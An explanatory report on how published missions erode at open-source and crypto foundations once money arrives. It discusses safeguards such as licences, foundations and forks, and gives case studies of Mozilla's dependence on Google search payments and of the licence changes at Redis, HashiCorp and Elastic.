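# How founding missions erode in open-source and crypto foundations as money arrives

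## What erosion of a mission means and what is supposed to prevent it

Open-source software projects and cryptocurrency networks often begin by publishing their principles, and many set up a nonprofit to uphold them. Volunteers write much of the early code, partly because of those principles. Money usually comes later, from customers, sponsors, investors or the sale of digital tokens, and it can create reasons to abandon a principle. The same problem is also relevant to AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have published safety commitments and depend on outside capital.

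Redis, a database that many websites use for fast access to data, is one example. In August 2018 the company that sponsors it changed the terms on some add-ons, and users feared for the core program. The company replied that the core's licence, a permissive one called BSD, "will always remain BSD" (Redis 2018), and the program's creator, known as antirez, gave the same assurance. In March 2024 the company dropped that licence for all future versions (Redis 2024). The programmer Simon Willison (2024) noted that this came after fifteen years and contributions from more than 700 people. The company went back to an open-source licence in 2025, and antirez judged that the community had never accepted the replacement for BSD.

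### Erosion, adaptation and capture

A founding mission is the purpose and principles that an organisation or project published when it began, whether in a charter, a manifesto, a licence promise or its legal articles. The mission erodes when the organisation drops, weakens or ignores a published commitment after coming to depend on money it would lose by keeping that commitment. Identifying erosion therefore requires a published text and evidence that the dependence came first, but not proof of motive, which organisations seldom record.

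Honest adaptation changes the means but keeps the principle. The Apache Software Foundation, which looks after several hundred programs, hesitated for some time before it adopted Git, a newer tool for managing code, but its purpose did not depend on which tool it used. Other cases are harder to judge because organisations usually describe erosion as adaptation. Redis argued in 2024 that keeping its add-ons apart from the core had betrayed the project's original manifesto, which opposed complexity, and that a single new licence would fix this. The change still counts as erosion as defined here, because the 2018 promise concerned the licence itself and the company conceded that Redis no longer met the definition of open source kept by the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that approves such licences.

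Capture means an outside payer gains control of the organisation's decisions. It often leads to erosion, but either can happen without the other. Managers can abandon a principle because they guess that a payer would like it, and a payer can control a board for years without asking it to break any promise.

Some losses fall outside all three terms. *Techno-Utopians, Scammers, and Bullshitters* (Winecoff and Lenhard, 2023) describes how Bitcoin mining, the computing contest that adds entries to the currency's shared ledger, passed from scattered individuals to a few coordinated pools. The pools formed because lone miners had almost no chance of winning a reward. Nobody withdrew a commitment to decentralisation, but anyone who joined because of it might reasonably feel they had lost it.

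### The legal and technical forms

A foundation is a nonprofit body that holds a project's money, name or other assets for a stated purpose. Dirk Riehle, a professor of open-source software, describes it as the steward of the code, meant to make the software's survival depend less on the people who started it. Many foundations own the copyright in everything their projects produce. They acquire it through a contributor agreement, a contract in which an outside programmer signs over the copyright or, in a weaker form, grants only the right to relicense the work. Riehle argues for a single owner because one body can then set the licence and defend it in court. But whoever controls that owner can also change the licence terms. A company that collects such agreements has the same power, without a charitable purpose to limit it.

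An open-source licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code for any purpose. Permissive licences such as BSD allow others to use the code in closed products, while reciprocal ones such as the GPL require derived code to carry the same licence. A source-available licence lets people read the code but forbids some uses, usually offering a competing commercial service.

A fork is a copy of a project's code, or of a blockchain's rules and history, that other people continue under their own control. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, with no central operator. Forking a program takes little effort at first, because anyone can freely copy the code. When a blockchain splits, everyone who held coins before the split normally holds them on both sides, and each side's coins trade at their own market price.

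A token is a tradable unit on a blockchain, and it may also carry a vote on how a project is run. A treasury is the money or tokens that a foundation or protocol uses to pay for its work. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Under Delaware law, only shareholders above a minimum holding may sue to enforce this duty, so the public that the company is meant to benefit cannot.

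### The kinds of money that arrive

A project can earn royalties from one large customer by controlling something the customer wants, such as the default search box in a web browser. If that contract provides most of the project's budget, the customer can influence decisions without a seat on the board, because managers will weigh any principle the customer dislikes against the risk of losing the contract.

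Corporate sponsorship spreads a foundation's financial dependence over more funders. According to Riehle, firms pay because they share development costs and because a free component lower in the stack leaves customers with more to spend on the sponsor's own product. IBM backed Linux when its own operating system was losing to Windows, and so gained a way to limit what Microsoft could charge. A sponsor with that motive wants the software to stay cheap and available. Most founding missions include similar aims, but the motive gives the sponsor no reason to pay for principles that go beyond them.

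Venture capitalists buy shares expecting to sell them for much more, so the company has a limited time to increase in value. In *Open Source Foundations Considered Helpful*, Governor attributes the recent series of licence changes to investors and executives who came to believe that open source was holding down returns, at a time when capital had become harder to raise. Governor is an analyst at RedMonk, whose clients include Redis, HashiCorp and Amazon's cloud business, so the firm has commercial ties to both sides of the dispute.

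A project with a token treasury issues its own currency, keeps a share and pays staff from it, so its budget moves with the market. Bitcoin's price fell by about three-quarters between November 2021 and June 2022, and a foundation that held only bitcoin would have lost the same share of its funds. People paid from such a treasury have a constant interest in whatever raises the token's price. Winecoff and Lenhard interviewed 21 people working on blockchain projects and eight investors in 2022, and heard that the way platforms raise money sets groups of stakeholders against one another. The interviewees thought a renewed commitment to the original ideals might help, but were mostly sceptical that it would. Winecoff and Lenhard found many of the interviewees through personal contacts, during a market collapse. The interviews are good evidence that insiders recognise the conflict, but weaker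 evidence of how often it affects a project's decisions.

### Older theories of why missions give way

Sociologists described this pattern long before software existed. In *Oligarchy*, an extract from his 1911 book *Political Parties*, Michels studied European socialist parties and trade unions, especially in Germany, and concluded that organisation itself produces rule by a few. A large membership cannot make decisions directly, so it delegates them. The delegates gain skill and experience, which makes them hard to replace, and eventually become professionals whom the members no longer control. Michels thought control by ordinary members weakened as an organisation and its treasury grew.

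*Organizations*, an encyclopedia survey of the field by Blau, Perrow and colleagues, summarises the argument for how this affects an organisation's purpose. Leaders need a strong organisation to carry out a radical programme, so they concentrate on protecting the organisation and will trade the programme for a milder one if that keeps powerful opponents quiet. This can happen without anyone being bribed. Robert Merton later called the general process, in which a means becomes an end in itself, displacement of goals.

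Philip Selznick traced the pressure on an organisation's mission to outside groups. His 1949 book studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency for dams and regional development that faced hostile local interests. The agency brought some of its opponents into its leadership, which Selznick called co-optation. This gained it local acceptance but fundamentally changed its official policies. *On Sustaining Research Agendas* (Hirsch, Baol and colleagues, 2015) reprints a talk from the book's fiftieth anniversary in which Selznick still warned against letting co-optation compromise too many of an organisation's goals. The people a foundation must avoid offending are likely to be its funders.

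Writers on nonprofits use the term "mission drift" for a slower kind of erosion. A charity finds a source of income and hires staff to serve it, and the next year's plan treats both as fixed. The charter may never change, and the drift shows in budgets and hiring before it shows in any text, so it is hard to catch with a rule about amendments.

Michels overstated the tendency toward oligarchy when he called it a law. Blau and colleagues point to the International Typographical Union, the American printers' union, where two internal parties competed for office and kept a permanent ruling group from forming. Researchers traced this to the union's many clubs and strong local branches, which trained rival leaders and gave opponents a base. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) disputes Michels as a theorist but grants that professional functionaries tend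 to take over large parties. If the printers' case generalises, a project with independent centres of power should keep to its mission longer than one with a single office and a single payroll.

### How much foundations differ

Software foundations have very little in common. *A Survey of Software Foundations in Open Source* (Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot, 2020) classifies 101 of them from their public documents. Only 57 support the development of particular programs; the rest mainly promote free software in general. Some look after a single project, while the .NET Foundation listed 556. For 45 foundations, the survey could not find one or more of the mission, organisation, projects and bylaws. Bylaws were the hardest to find. Outsiders may therefore lack the documents they need to hold a foundation to its commitments.

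The study then looked closely at 27 foundations that were international, independent and well documented, and that supported software. Most had little say in the daily running of their projects, so a foundation can own a program's name without directing its programmers' work. The Open Source Geospatial Foundation says it has no interest in controlling its projects, whereas the .NET Foundation subjects each of its projects to a governance process that its board adopts.

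Under the rules in force around 2020, control of the foundations themselves varied as much. Apache's members elected nine directors every year. The Mozilla Foundation had no members, and its board chose its own successors. At the Cloud Foundry Foundation, "Platinum" member companies elected some directors and "Gold" member companies elected others. Six of the 27 foundations made payment a condition of membership. Someone who wanted to redirect one of these foundations would have to win over the members at Apache, persuade a handful of directors at Mozilla, or, at Cloud Foundry, do it in part by paying a fee.

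### The safeguards

A safeguard is any legal, technical or social arrangement meant to make a commitment hard to abandon. Seven kinds recur in software and cryptocurrency projects.

| Safeguard | How it protects a commitment | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable licence | Users keep the rights they received with a released version | The owner may set new terms for the next version |
| Foundation ownership of name and assets | A company cannot sell or close what it does not own | The foundation's own board may change course |
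| Supermajority rule for amendments | A bare majority cannot rewrite the charter | Officers can ignore or reinterpret a text they cannot amend |
| Mission guardian: a person or body without the investors' financial interest that has power over a company | The guardian can veto a decision or replace directors | It needs information, and the will to use its power |
| Token vote | Holders can refuse or reverse a proposal | Votes usually follow wealth, and managers may act without asking |
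| Freedom to fork | Dissenters can leave with the code or the ledger | They leave without the name and usually without the money |
| Courts and public officials | An outsider can compel compliance | Few people have the right to sue, and cases are slow |

Foundation ownership has a good record of protecting projects when a sponsor closes. Weaveworks, the company behind a widely used deployment tool called Flux, closed early in 2024. Flux belonged to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a branch of the Linux Foundation. Governor, who discloses a friendship with Weaveworks' chief executive, lists more than a dozen firms that stepped forward to support the tool, including Microsoft and Cisco. Because those firms wanted Flux to survive, the case offers little evidence of what a foundation does when its backers want to abandon a principle.

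Voting thresholds can be very high. Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot found that the Eclipse Foundation's board had to be unanimous on licensing matters, though a simple majority settled most others. But Michels wrote of rules meant to restrain leaders that "it is the laws which gradually weaken, and not the leaders". The early leagues of Italian farm workers required a four-fifths vote to elect a chief, and a written mandate signed by every member before any wage negotiation. Such methods fell out of use as organisations grew and their business became more complicated.

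Unlike everything else in the table, the freedom to fork requires nobody's permission, but using it takes people who can carry on the work. A RedMonk colleague quoted by Governor says Redis was easier to fork than some programs, if only because it had many outside contributors, and cautions that not every relicensed project can or will be forked.

Public officials enforce missions mainly at charities. In the United States, the state attorney general can normally sue over the misuse of charitable assets, while donors and users usually cannot. Enforcement can therefore depend heavily on one office's priorities and budget.

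### Four verdicts, and the choice of cases

This report gives each safeguard in the following cases one of four verdicts. A safeguard held if it stopped a real attempt to override it, bent if it yielded in part, and failed if someone overrode it. It is untested if nobody with power has yet tried to override it. The verdicts apply to individual safeguards rather than whole organisations because one episode can produce several. When Redis changed its terms, its public promise failed, but the old licence stayed in force for versions already released, as the company confirmed.

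An "untested" rule may be so strong that nobody bothers to attack it, or nobody may have had a reason to attack it yet. Neither case leaves an attempt to record, so an outsider can't tell them apart.

The eight cases, some of them pairs, range from Mozilla and Debian to Bitcoin and the token-governed exchange Uniswap. All have a published principle, a sum of money that conflicted with it, and a public dispute that left statements, votes or legal papers. OpenAI and Anthropic follow for comparison. This selection favours well-known projects and loud conflicts. It misses foundations that kept their word without incident and those that drifted so gradually that nobody objected, so counting the safeguards that held and failed here cannot show how often safeguards work in general. A random sample would be better, but the records for one hardly exist. Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot found that most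 foundations make it hard to see old minutes or past committee membership, which rules out following them over time.

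## Mozilla: a charity whose company lives on search payments

Mozilla makes Firefox, a free web browser, and for two decades it has covered most of its costs by selling the browser's default search position. The project began in 1998. In 2003 its leaders founded the Mozilla Foundation, a charity, and pledged to the public and the US tax authority that it would "guard the open nature of the internet". Mozilla (2025) still called this pledge its north star in a strategy paper. In 2005 the Foundation created the Mozilla Corporation, a wholly owned taxable company. According to the encyclopedia article *Mozilla Corporation*, the company took over Firefox and dealings with business partners, while the Foundation concentrated on governance and policy.

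This arrangement lets a charity run a commercial business without selling shares in it. The company pays tax and signs contracts like any other, but no investor can demand a return. OpenAI later also put a company under a nonprofit, though it took money from outside investors.

The Mozilla Manifesto, a statement of principles published in 2007, calls privacy and security fundamental, says people must be able to shape their own experience of the internet, and accepts commercial activity as long as profit and public benefit stay in balance. It does not rule out any particular source of income. Mozilla already knew that most of its money came from Google, which had supplied 85% of the Corporation's $66.8 million revenue in 2006.

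### Dependence on one payer

When someone searches from Firefox's address bar, the default search engine shows ads beside the results and pays Mozilla part of the revenue. Mozilla's income therefore depends on how many people use Firefox and how much the search engine earns from each search. Google earns more per search than its rivals, so it can usually offer more to be the default.

Mozilla reported about $323 million in royalties in 2014, nearly all of it from search. Royalties made up 98% of its revenue that year, 88% in 2021, 86% in 2022 and 76% in 2023. Google's share is somewhat smaller because other search engines pay too. Mozilla's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, testified in 2025 that Firefox brought in about 90% of revenue and that Google paid about 85% of that, which comes to a little over three-quarters of the total.

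The lower percentage in 2023 is less encouraging than it looks, because investment gains lifted total revenue. gHacks' *Firefox-maker Mozilla's boosted revenue significantly in 2023* (2024) pointed out that royalties fell that year, as did the subscription and advertising income that Mozilla had hoped would replace them. Mozilla linked the lower royalties to distribution deals that had not been renewed. Its expenses rose by $71 million to $496 million while its main business earned less.

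Google depends on Mozilla far less than Mozilla depends on Google. Google paid $26.3 billion to browser makers, phone makers and mobile carriers in 2021, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2024). Mozilla's royalties from all its partners that year equalled about 2% of this sum. Losing the contract would barely affect Google but would force Mozilla to shrink drastically, so Mozilla's managers have far more reason to avoid a quarrel.

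In November 2014 Mozilla switched from Google to Yahoo as its default search engine in the United States, under a five-year agreement. The news site Recode later reported that Yahoo had guaranteed $375 million a year. Mozilla's revenue rose from $330 million in 2014 to $562 million in 2017. The contract let Mozilla leave and still collect the payments if an unacceptable buyer took over Yahoo. After Verizon bought Yahoo in 2017, Mozilla used that clause and returned to Google. Yahoo's new owner sued, Mozilla countersued, and the settlement helped raise Mozilla's 2019 revenue to $828 million.

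The exit clause held, and Mozilla had shown that it could bargain well when two companies wanted the same position. But the clause only let Mozilla leave a bad payer, and it still had to find a better one. Mozilla later told a US court that the Yahoo years had shown how strongly its users preferred Google.

### Advertising, and the end of the advocacy division

Mozilla's search for other income led it towards advertising. In June 2024 it bought Anonym, a company that two former Meta executives had founded in 2022. Anonym uses a sealed computing environment to compare records of who saw an advertisement with records of who bought the product, and gives the advertiser only aggregate results. A month later Mozilla began testing a related system of its own in Firefox, switched on by default, in which the browser recorded some advertising results and reported them in aggregate. The privacy group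 noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that Mozilla had never asked users.

Mozilla argued that advertising pays for much of the web and that somebody should build a less intrusive version. This is plausibly honest adaptation, and the Manifesto's acceptance of commerce leaves room for it. Turning the system on by default is harder to defend. If people must be able to shape their own experience, Mozilla should have asked them before enabling a new advertising function, even one that collects little. It bent the Manifesto's principle of user control by switching the system on itself and leaving users to opt out.

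In November 2024, the Foundation laid off 30% of its staff and dropped its advocacy division, according to a TechCrunch headline shared in an online exchange between Figuière and BohwaZ. The division had campaigned on privacy and internet policy. The Foundation said it was reorganising to become more agile and that advocacy would remain part of its work in other forms.

The Foundation's budget also comes mostly from its subsidiaries. Mozilla reported that in 2023 the Foundation received $7.8 million in donations and grants and $18.6 million in royalties from the Corporation and other Mozilla entities. Mozilla nonetheless described the Foundation's financial outlook as strong. One participant in the exchange noted that the fees the companies pay for the brands had grown by $3 million, so a sudden loss of their support does not seem to explain the cuts. There is also no public record that Google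 wanted the campaigners gone.

The cuts look like mission drift. Mozilla still said in its 2025 annual report that the Foundation "has always been dedicated to" research, thinking and advocacy. No safeguard applied, because Mozilla had never promised to keep an advocacy division and a foundation's board may normally close a programme without asking anyone.

### The promise never to sell data

Firefox had long operated under an open-source licence and a privacy notice. On 26 February 2025 Mozilla added terms of use. Under these terms, users who entered information through Firefox gave Mozilla a worldwide, royalty-free licence to use that information to help them "navigate, experience, and interact with online content". Many readers took this as a claim on everything they typed. Mozilla had also removed the answer "Nope. Never have, never will" from a question on its website about whether Firefox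 sold personal data.

Mozilla said it needed the licence for ordinary functions, such as sending a typed address to the right website. It said it dropped the promise because some laws define a sale of data very broadly. California's privacy law, for instance, covers disclosing personal information to another company for money or "other valuable consideration". Mozilla acknowledged sharing some data with partners to make Firefox commercially viable, including data related to advertisements on the new-tab page and sponsored search suggestions. It said it removed identifying details or shared only aggregate data.

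Two days later Mozilla rewrote the terms. The new version limited the licence to doing what the user asks with the content and stated that Mozilla gained no ownership of it, but Mozilla did not restore the flat promise.

The legal explanation is credible, but it also counts against Mozilla. The data sharing began before Mozilla removed the promise, so if the sharing might legally be a sale, the promise had already been doubtful for some time. Mozilla could have kept a narrower commitment, such as never selling browsing histories or anything that identifies a person. Instead it described its practices in a privacy notice, which it can amend. This counts as erosion because Mozilla already relied on advertising income that the promise put at legal risk. The promise failed as a safeguard, and public protest worked only in part, winning better wording on the licence but nothing on the sale of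 data.

### The turn to AI

In December 2025 Mozilla appointed Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, previously general manager of Firefox, as the Corporation's chief executive. He said Firefox would become a modern AI browser and that people should always be able to turn its AI features off. Many Firefox users replied angrily that they had chosen the browser to avoid such features. Mozilla then promised a single off switch, and in February 2026 Firefox 148 added a setting that blocks existing and future AI features.

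Money was one reason for the new direction. Mozilla's strategy paper defined success partly as having all its organisations use AI to advance the Manifesto, and partly as "revenue diversification beyond search". heise online's *Mozilla Reorganizes Firefox Leadership and Focuses on AI* reported that Firefox's desktop market share had stagnated at 3 to 4%. This limited how much Mozilla could earn from search. By August 2026, Mozilla was adding AI web search and automatic tab grouping to Smart Window, an AI mode still in beta, according to *Firefox Smart Window adds AI web search, automatic tab groups, and more* (Mendes, 2026).

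Mozilla had never promised a browser without AI, so adding it broke no commitment. The relevant principle was user control, which Mozilla upheld better here than it had with advertising. The switch for turning off AI features is easy to find and also covers future ones. But users still have to opt out, and keeping the switch costs Mozilla little while AI features earn little. Upholding user control would be harder if a large AI partner paid Mozilla according to how many people used the partner's product.

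Enzor-DeMeo told The Verge that Mozilla might bring in another $150 million by blocking ad blockers in Firefox, but that he did not want to do it because it felt "off-mission". This is modest evidence that the mission still restrains Mozilla's leaders, since the estimate was his own and nobody is known to have formally proposed the plan.

### The antitrust case

The greatest threat to Mozilla's income was a lawsuit against Google. The US Department of Justice and a group of states sued in 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads shown with search results. The contracts that made Google the default search engine, including Mozilla's, were part of the violation. The plaintiffs then asked the judge to stop Google from making nearly all payments for default placement.

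Mozilla opposed this. Muhlheim testified that its US revenue "would drop precipitously" with another provider, because no other provider could pay as much for the traffic. He said this could start a spiral that put Firefox out of business, in which Mozilla would have less to spend on the browser, users would leave, and search income would fall again. The judge accepted that the danger was real. In the remedies ruling of September 2025, the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) reasoned that browser makers deprived of Google's money would have to either keep Google as the default for nothing, which would save Google billions, or accept a weaker search engine that paid less.

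The ruling let Google keep paying for default placement but banned exclusive contracts for six years, and the final judgment limited default deals to one year at a time. Mozilla kept its income but could no longer rely on a long contract. Mehta declined to ban payments "at this time", partly because AI companies had begun to compete with search engines, and said the court would reconsider if competition did not recover.

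Google appealed in January 2026. Mulholland (2026), in *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, cited testimony from Apple and Mozilla that they chose Google for its quality. The government also appealed and asked for the payment ban. TechCentral.ie's *Mozilla says stricter antitrust measures against Google ‘threaten Firefox’* (2026) reported that Mozilla filed a brief in August saying a ban could drive it out of the browser market. The brief cited Mozilla's research, which suggested that revenue would fall sharply if Microsoft's Bing replaced Google. Mozilla said it was not taking sides in the wider case.

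The government's reply, in the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), relies on a 1961 Supreme Court decision about the chemical company du Pont. The government reads that decision to mean that a court must first find a remedy that restores competition, and may weigh harm to third parties only when choosing among effective remedies. It argues that Mehta never decided whether competition could recover without a payment ban, and that he had no power to trade competition in search for competition among browsers. It adds that companies used to a share of monopoly profits will have to adjust. The appeals court had not scheduled oral argument when the government filed the brief on 21 October 2026.

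The case put Mozilla, a charity founded to keep the internet open, in the awkward position of defending payments that a court had found to be part of an illegal monopoly. Mozilla has a serious argument that losing Firefox would further concentrate the market for browser engines, the software that turns a page's code into what people see. Firefox runs on its own engine, while nearly every other large browser uses one from Google or Apple. But Mozilla would have a strong financial reason to make this argument even if it were weak, so outsiders can't easily separate its judgement from its interest.

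In late 2026 the payments continue while the appeal is pending. Rijo (2026) reported in *Startpage wins built-in Firefox search slot in 5 European countries* that the search engine Startpage had become a built-in option in August, and in October Mozilla launched Firefox Enterprise for organisations. Neither is likely to soon replace search payments of hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

### What charitable ownership protected

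On a favourable reading, ownership by a charity kept an independent browser alive. Opera, a small commercial rival, gave up its own engine in 2013 and adopted Google's. Microsoft, which had far more money, did the same with its Edge browser in 2020. An investor looking at Firefox's shrinking audience might well have demanded the same saving. Two cases cannot prove what investors would have done, but they make it plausible that having an owner with no need for profit helped keep Firefox independent.

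On the other reading, the charity's ownership of the company could not make up for dependence on one customer. Fortune (2024) noted the criticism that Mozilla had not done enough with Google's money to set Firefox apart. Mozilla's structure did not oblige it to save more or to find a second large customer while Google was paying well. When Mozilla looked for other income, it turned to advertising, where its privacy promises were hardest to keep.

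The second reading explains more of what happened after 2024. Managers answerable to a charity changed the terms of use and ended the advocacy division. No shareholder forced them to, and there is no sign that Google asked them to, so the record shows the mission eroding without outside capture. The first reading still helps explain why Firefox survived. Charitable ownership determines who can sell the company, but Mozilla's difficulty has been its source of funding.

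Nonprofit ownership is untested as a barrier to a sale, because no buyer is known to have made a serious attempt. Enforcement by the state attorney general is also untested. In June 2026 a new nonprofit called Mozilla.org took over the operating companies and the trademarks from the Foundation. The Foundation appoints most of Mozilla.org's board, and Mozilla says the group "will always remain non-profit owned and controlled". But Mozilla.org also pays the Foundation an annual operating grant, so the Foundation now relies for money on the body it is supposed to oversee.

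The freedom to fork Firefox is also untested, since Mozilla has never tried to close the code. Volunteers publish variants such as LibreWolf, which removes Mozilla's data collection. Dissatisfied users can switch to these, but the variants rely on Mozilla's engineers for the browser engine and its security fixes, and Google's payments fund most of that work.

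## Redis and HashiCorp: companies that changed their open-source licences

Redis and HashiCorp, unlike Mozilla, restricted the licences on code that had been open. Both companies answered to investors rather than to a charity, and outsiders forked the last open version of each company's code.

### How a company changes a licence

Released versions keep their licence, so a company can apply a more restrictive one only to later versions. To do that, it needs the right to include other people's contributions under the new terms.

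A contributor agreement can give a company the right to relicense outsiders' code. MongoDB, a database company, had collected such agreements, so in October 2018 it could move its program from the AGPL, a reciprocal licence that also covers software offered over a network, to a source-available licence. Without them, it would have had to keep outsiders' code under the AGPL. *Why Memory Components Fail* (Dmitrenko, 2026), a study of eight years of licence changes, attributes every change in its catalogue, including the one at Redis, to the use of contributor agreements.

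Redis seems not to have needed contributor agreements to change its licence. DeVault (2024) pointed out in *Redict is an independent, copyleft fork of Redis®* that the company did not own the copyright in the code. It relied on the BSD licence, which lets anyone add restrictions to a new version as long as the original notice stays in place. The company's announcement made a contributor agreement compulsory only "going forward". A programmer who had refused to sign one would have gained no protection, because the BSD licence had already given the company the right to add restrictions.

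Once the company has the rights, it publishes the next version on the new terms, in the usual place and under the usual name. Older versions still need maintenance, but Redis promised critical security fixes under the old licence only until it released version 9.0 of its free edition. It also kept the trademark and barred others from using "Redis" in product names, so although anyone could have published a restricted program based on Redis, only the company could call it the next version of Redis.

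Relicensing is much harder for projects without a dominant company. The Linux kernel has a reciprocal licence and a vast number of copyright owners, and *How open source foundations protect the licensing integrity of open source projects* (Dolan, 2023) called getting them all to agree impracticable and perhaps laughable. Even moving from one open-source licence to another can be slow. New contributions to LLVM, a toolkit for building compilers, have carried the Apache licence since 2019, but *Eight Years Later, LLVM Puts Relicensing to Bed* (Hall, 2026) reported in November that the relicensing was still not quite finished.

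### Redis

The 2018 assurance was part of a compromise in which Redis restricted the sale of its add-ons and promised not to change the core's licence. It said cloud providers were earning hundreds of millions of dollars from open-source code they had not developed. The add-ons had carried the AGPL, which the company dropped partly because it did not stop cloud providers from selling the software as a service. At the time, antirez credited the company with supporting his effort to keep the core open.

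The compromise lasted until 20 March 2024. From version 7.4, users had to choose between two source-available licences. One forbids offering Redis as a managed service, while the other, the Server Side Public License, allows it if the provider publishes the source of almost everything used to run the service, including its monitoring and backup software. Companies that ran Redis for their own purposes could continue without paying, but cloud providers had to negotiate. A Microsoft executive endorsed the new arrangement in the announcement.

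Two days later DeVault launched a fork called Redict. It used the LGPL, a reciprocal licence, and required no contributor agreement, so changing its terms would have needed the consent of every contributor. DeVault called this a much stronger promise than the one the company had made in 2018. On 28 March the Linux Foundation (2024) announced a larger fork, Valkey, which continued from Redis 7.2.4 under the BSD licence.

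In May 2025 the company added the AGPL as a third licence option, starting with Redis 8. In *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license*, chief executive Trollope (2025) wrote that the 2024 change had achieved its goal, because Amazon and Google now maintained their own fork, but had hurt the company's relationship with the community. When antirez rejoined Redis in late 2024, he found that colleagues had been debating the AGPL for a long time.

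So some people inside the company wanted an open licence on principle. But the financial risk had also fallen. Redis had rejected the AGPL in 2018 as too weak against cloud providers, but by 2025 the two providers Trollope named had already left, so a licence that would let them come back no longer put much revenue at risk.

Redis is open source again, but under the AGPL rather than the licence the company promised to keep. The AGPL requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to share the changes, and in 2018 the company reported that some large enterprises had policies against using the licence. Contributors must now sign an agreement that gives the company more legal power over new contributions than it had before 2024. DeVault has warned that Redis could use these agreements to change the licence again.

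### HashiCorp and Elastic

HashiCorp's best-known product is Terraform, which automatically sets up servers and networks that engineers describe in text files. On 10 August 2023 the company moved Terraform and several other tools from an open-source licence, the Mozilla Public License, to the Business Source License, which forbids use in live systems unless the publisher grants an exception. Each company writes its own exception, as Dolan noted, so products under it can have quite different rules. HashiCorp's exception let customers keep running Terraform for themselves but did not let rivals sell it as a competing service. HashiCorp left some libraries under the old licence.

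Within days of the licence change, a group of companies and individual programmers published a manifesto in which they asked HashiCorp to restore the open licence and said they would otherwise fork Terraform and put the fork in a foundation. HashiCorp did not restore it. The fork, now called OpenTofu, appeared within weeks and joined the Linux Foundation. Several signatories sold services built on Terraform, so they were defending their own businesses as well as a principle.

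IBM completed its purchase of HashiCorp on 27 February 2025. The purchase included the Terraform name and the rights HashiCorp had obtained from outside contributors, who had no say in the sale. Dolan had warned in 2023 that an acquisition could expose users of a single company's project to a change of licence, but HashiCorp changed Terraform's licence before the sale. Dmitrenko's account, which runs to May 2026, lists Redis, Elastic and the database InfluxDB as having returned to open source, but not Terraform.

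Elastic, which makes the search engine Elasticsearch, followed nearly the same sequence as Redis. In 2018 it promised never to change the Apache licence on its existing open code, but in January 2021 it moved to source-available terms. Amazon responded with a fork called OpenSearch. Elastic added the AGPL as an option in August 2024.

### The argument over cloud revenue

The companies argue that one firm pays most of the programmers, while a cloud provider with far more customers runs the finished program and keeps most of the income. Redis made this argument in 2018 and again in 2024, when it reported that most of its commercial sales went through the largest cloud providers. According to Dmitrenko, every major switch to one of these licences between 2018 and 2024 came with a similar complaint about cloud competition.

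Cloud providers' engineers contributed code to Redis, contrary to the claim that the providers contributed nothing. Visser (2025), in *Community Erosion Post License Change*, counted 24 people who had contributed code in roughly four months before the fork. Those who then stopped or cut back included engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and at Tencent, which also sells cloud services. Trollope made the more careful complaint that the providers did not contribute in proportion to what they earned. This is harder to refute, but nobody has agreed on the right proportion. The company that became Redis also started by selling hosting for a program that antirez wrote.

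Dolan observed that the relicensing companies themselves build on Linux and thousands of other open-source packages, and asked what they would do if those projects changed their licences too. AWS, explaining its support for Valkey, stressed how much time and money outsiders had invested in projects they could not easily abandon. Both critics have an interest in the matter, since Dolan's employer hosts Valkey and OpenTofu, and AWS sells a Valkey service.

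Dolan accepted that copyright owners may choose whatever licence they like. The critics' best objection was that the companies changed the terms after benefiting from people who had contributed code, written documentation and recommended the software because it was open. A company that sold source-available software from the start would have broken no promise, though it would probably have attracted fewer users and contributors.

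Dawn and Germonprez (2026), in *Freeriding and Rebellion*, followed the online record of the Elasticsearch, Terraform and Redis disputes and concluded that accusations of freeriding served to justify sudden, one-sided changes to a project's rules. The accusations could still be partly true. A company could have had a real problem with cloud competition and still had other remedies, such as negotiating with contributors before it acted.

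### How common such changes are

Dmitrenko's study covers 105 databases, search engines, AI tools and similar projects. Most came from a popularity ranking, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's project list and a survey of the field by practitioners. Dmitrenko then looked for five kinds of adverse event:

- a move from an open-source to a source-available licence
- the removal of features from the open edition in favour of a commercial product
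- the end of an open edition
- the abandonment of a code repository without a successor
- a takeover followed within 18 months by a narrowing of what was open

Each event needed a primary source, such as a company announcement or a change to a licence file. The catalogue includes forks and reversals, but they did not count as adverse.

The study found 29 adverse events at 25 projects (24% of the sample) between January 2018 and May 2026. Sixteen were changes to a source-available licence. The other thirteen included new paid editions and withdrawn features, so tracking only licence files would have missed nearly half of the events. The rate rose from about 2.7 events a year in 2018–2020 to about 4.2 in the most recent period.

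Ownership and funding predicted these events far better than the type of licence. Among projects controlled by a single company, about 39% of those with permissive licences and about 40% of those with reciprocal licences had an adverse event. The differences between the groups below are much larger.

| Who controlled the project, and how it was funded | Projects | Projects with an adverse event | Rate |
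|---|---|---|---|
| A single company with venture capital | 50 | 23 | 46% |
| A foundation, without a venture-backed company in charge of the work | 40 | 1 | 2.5% |
| A foundation, with one venture-backed company in charge of the work | 3 | 1 | Too few to estimate |
| All others | 12 | 0 | 0% |

The first two rows differ by a factor of about eighteen. Dmitrenko suggests that venture funds need a return within five to seven years, while databases stay in use for decades. If revenue from hosting or paid editions falls short, the company has a reason to restrict the free version.

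The comparison rests on a single event among the 40 foundation projects, and a second would cut the ratio to about nine. Rankings and foundation lists favour projects that survived, so volunteer projects that were quietly abandoned are probably missing. Dmitrenko added six projects by hand, and at least three of them had adverse events. The breakdown by source of funding adds up to 102 projects rather than 105. Investors might also prefer the kinds of project that would have become more restrictive anyway, in which case the funding may not be the cause. The difference between 23 projects in 50 and one in 40 is probably too large for these problems to explain, but the exact ratio means little.

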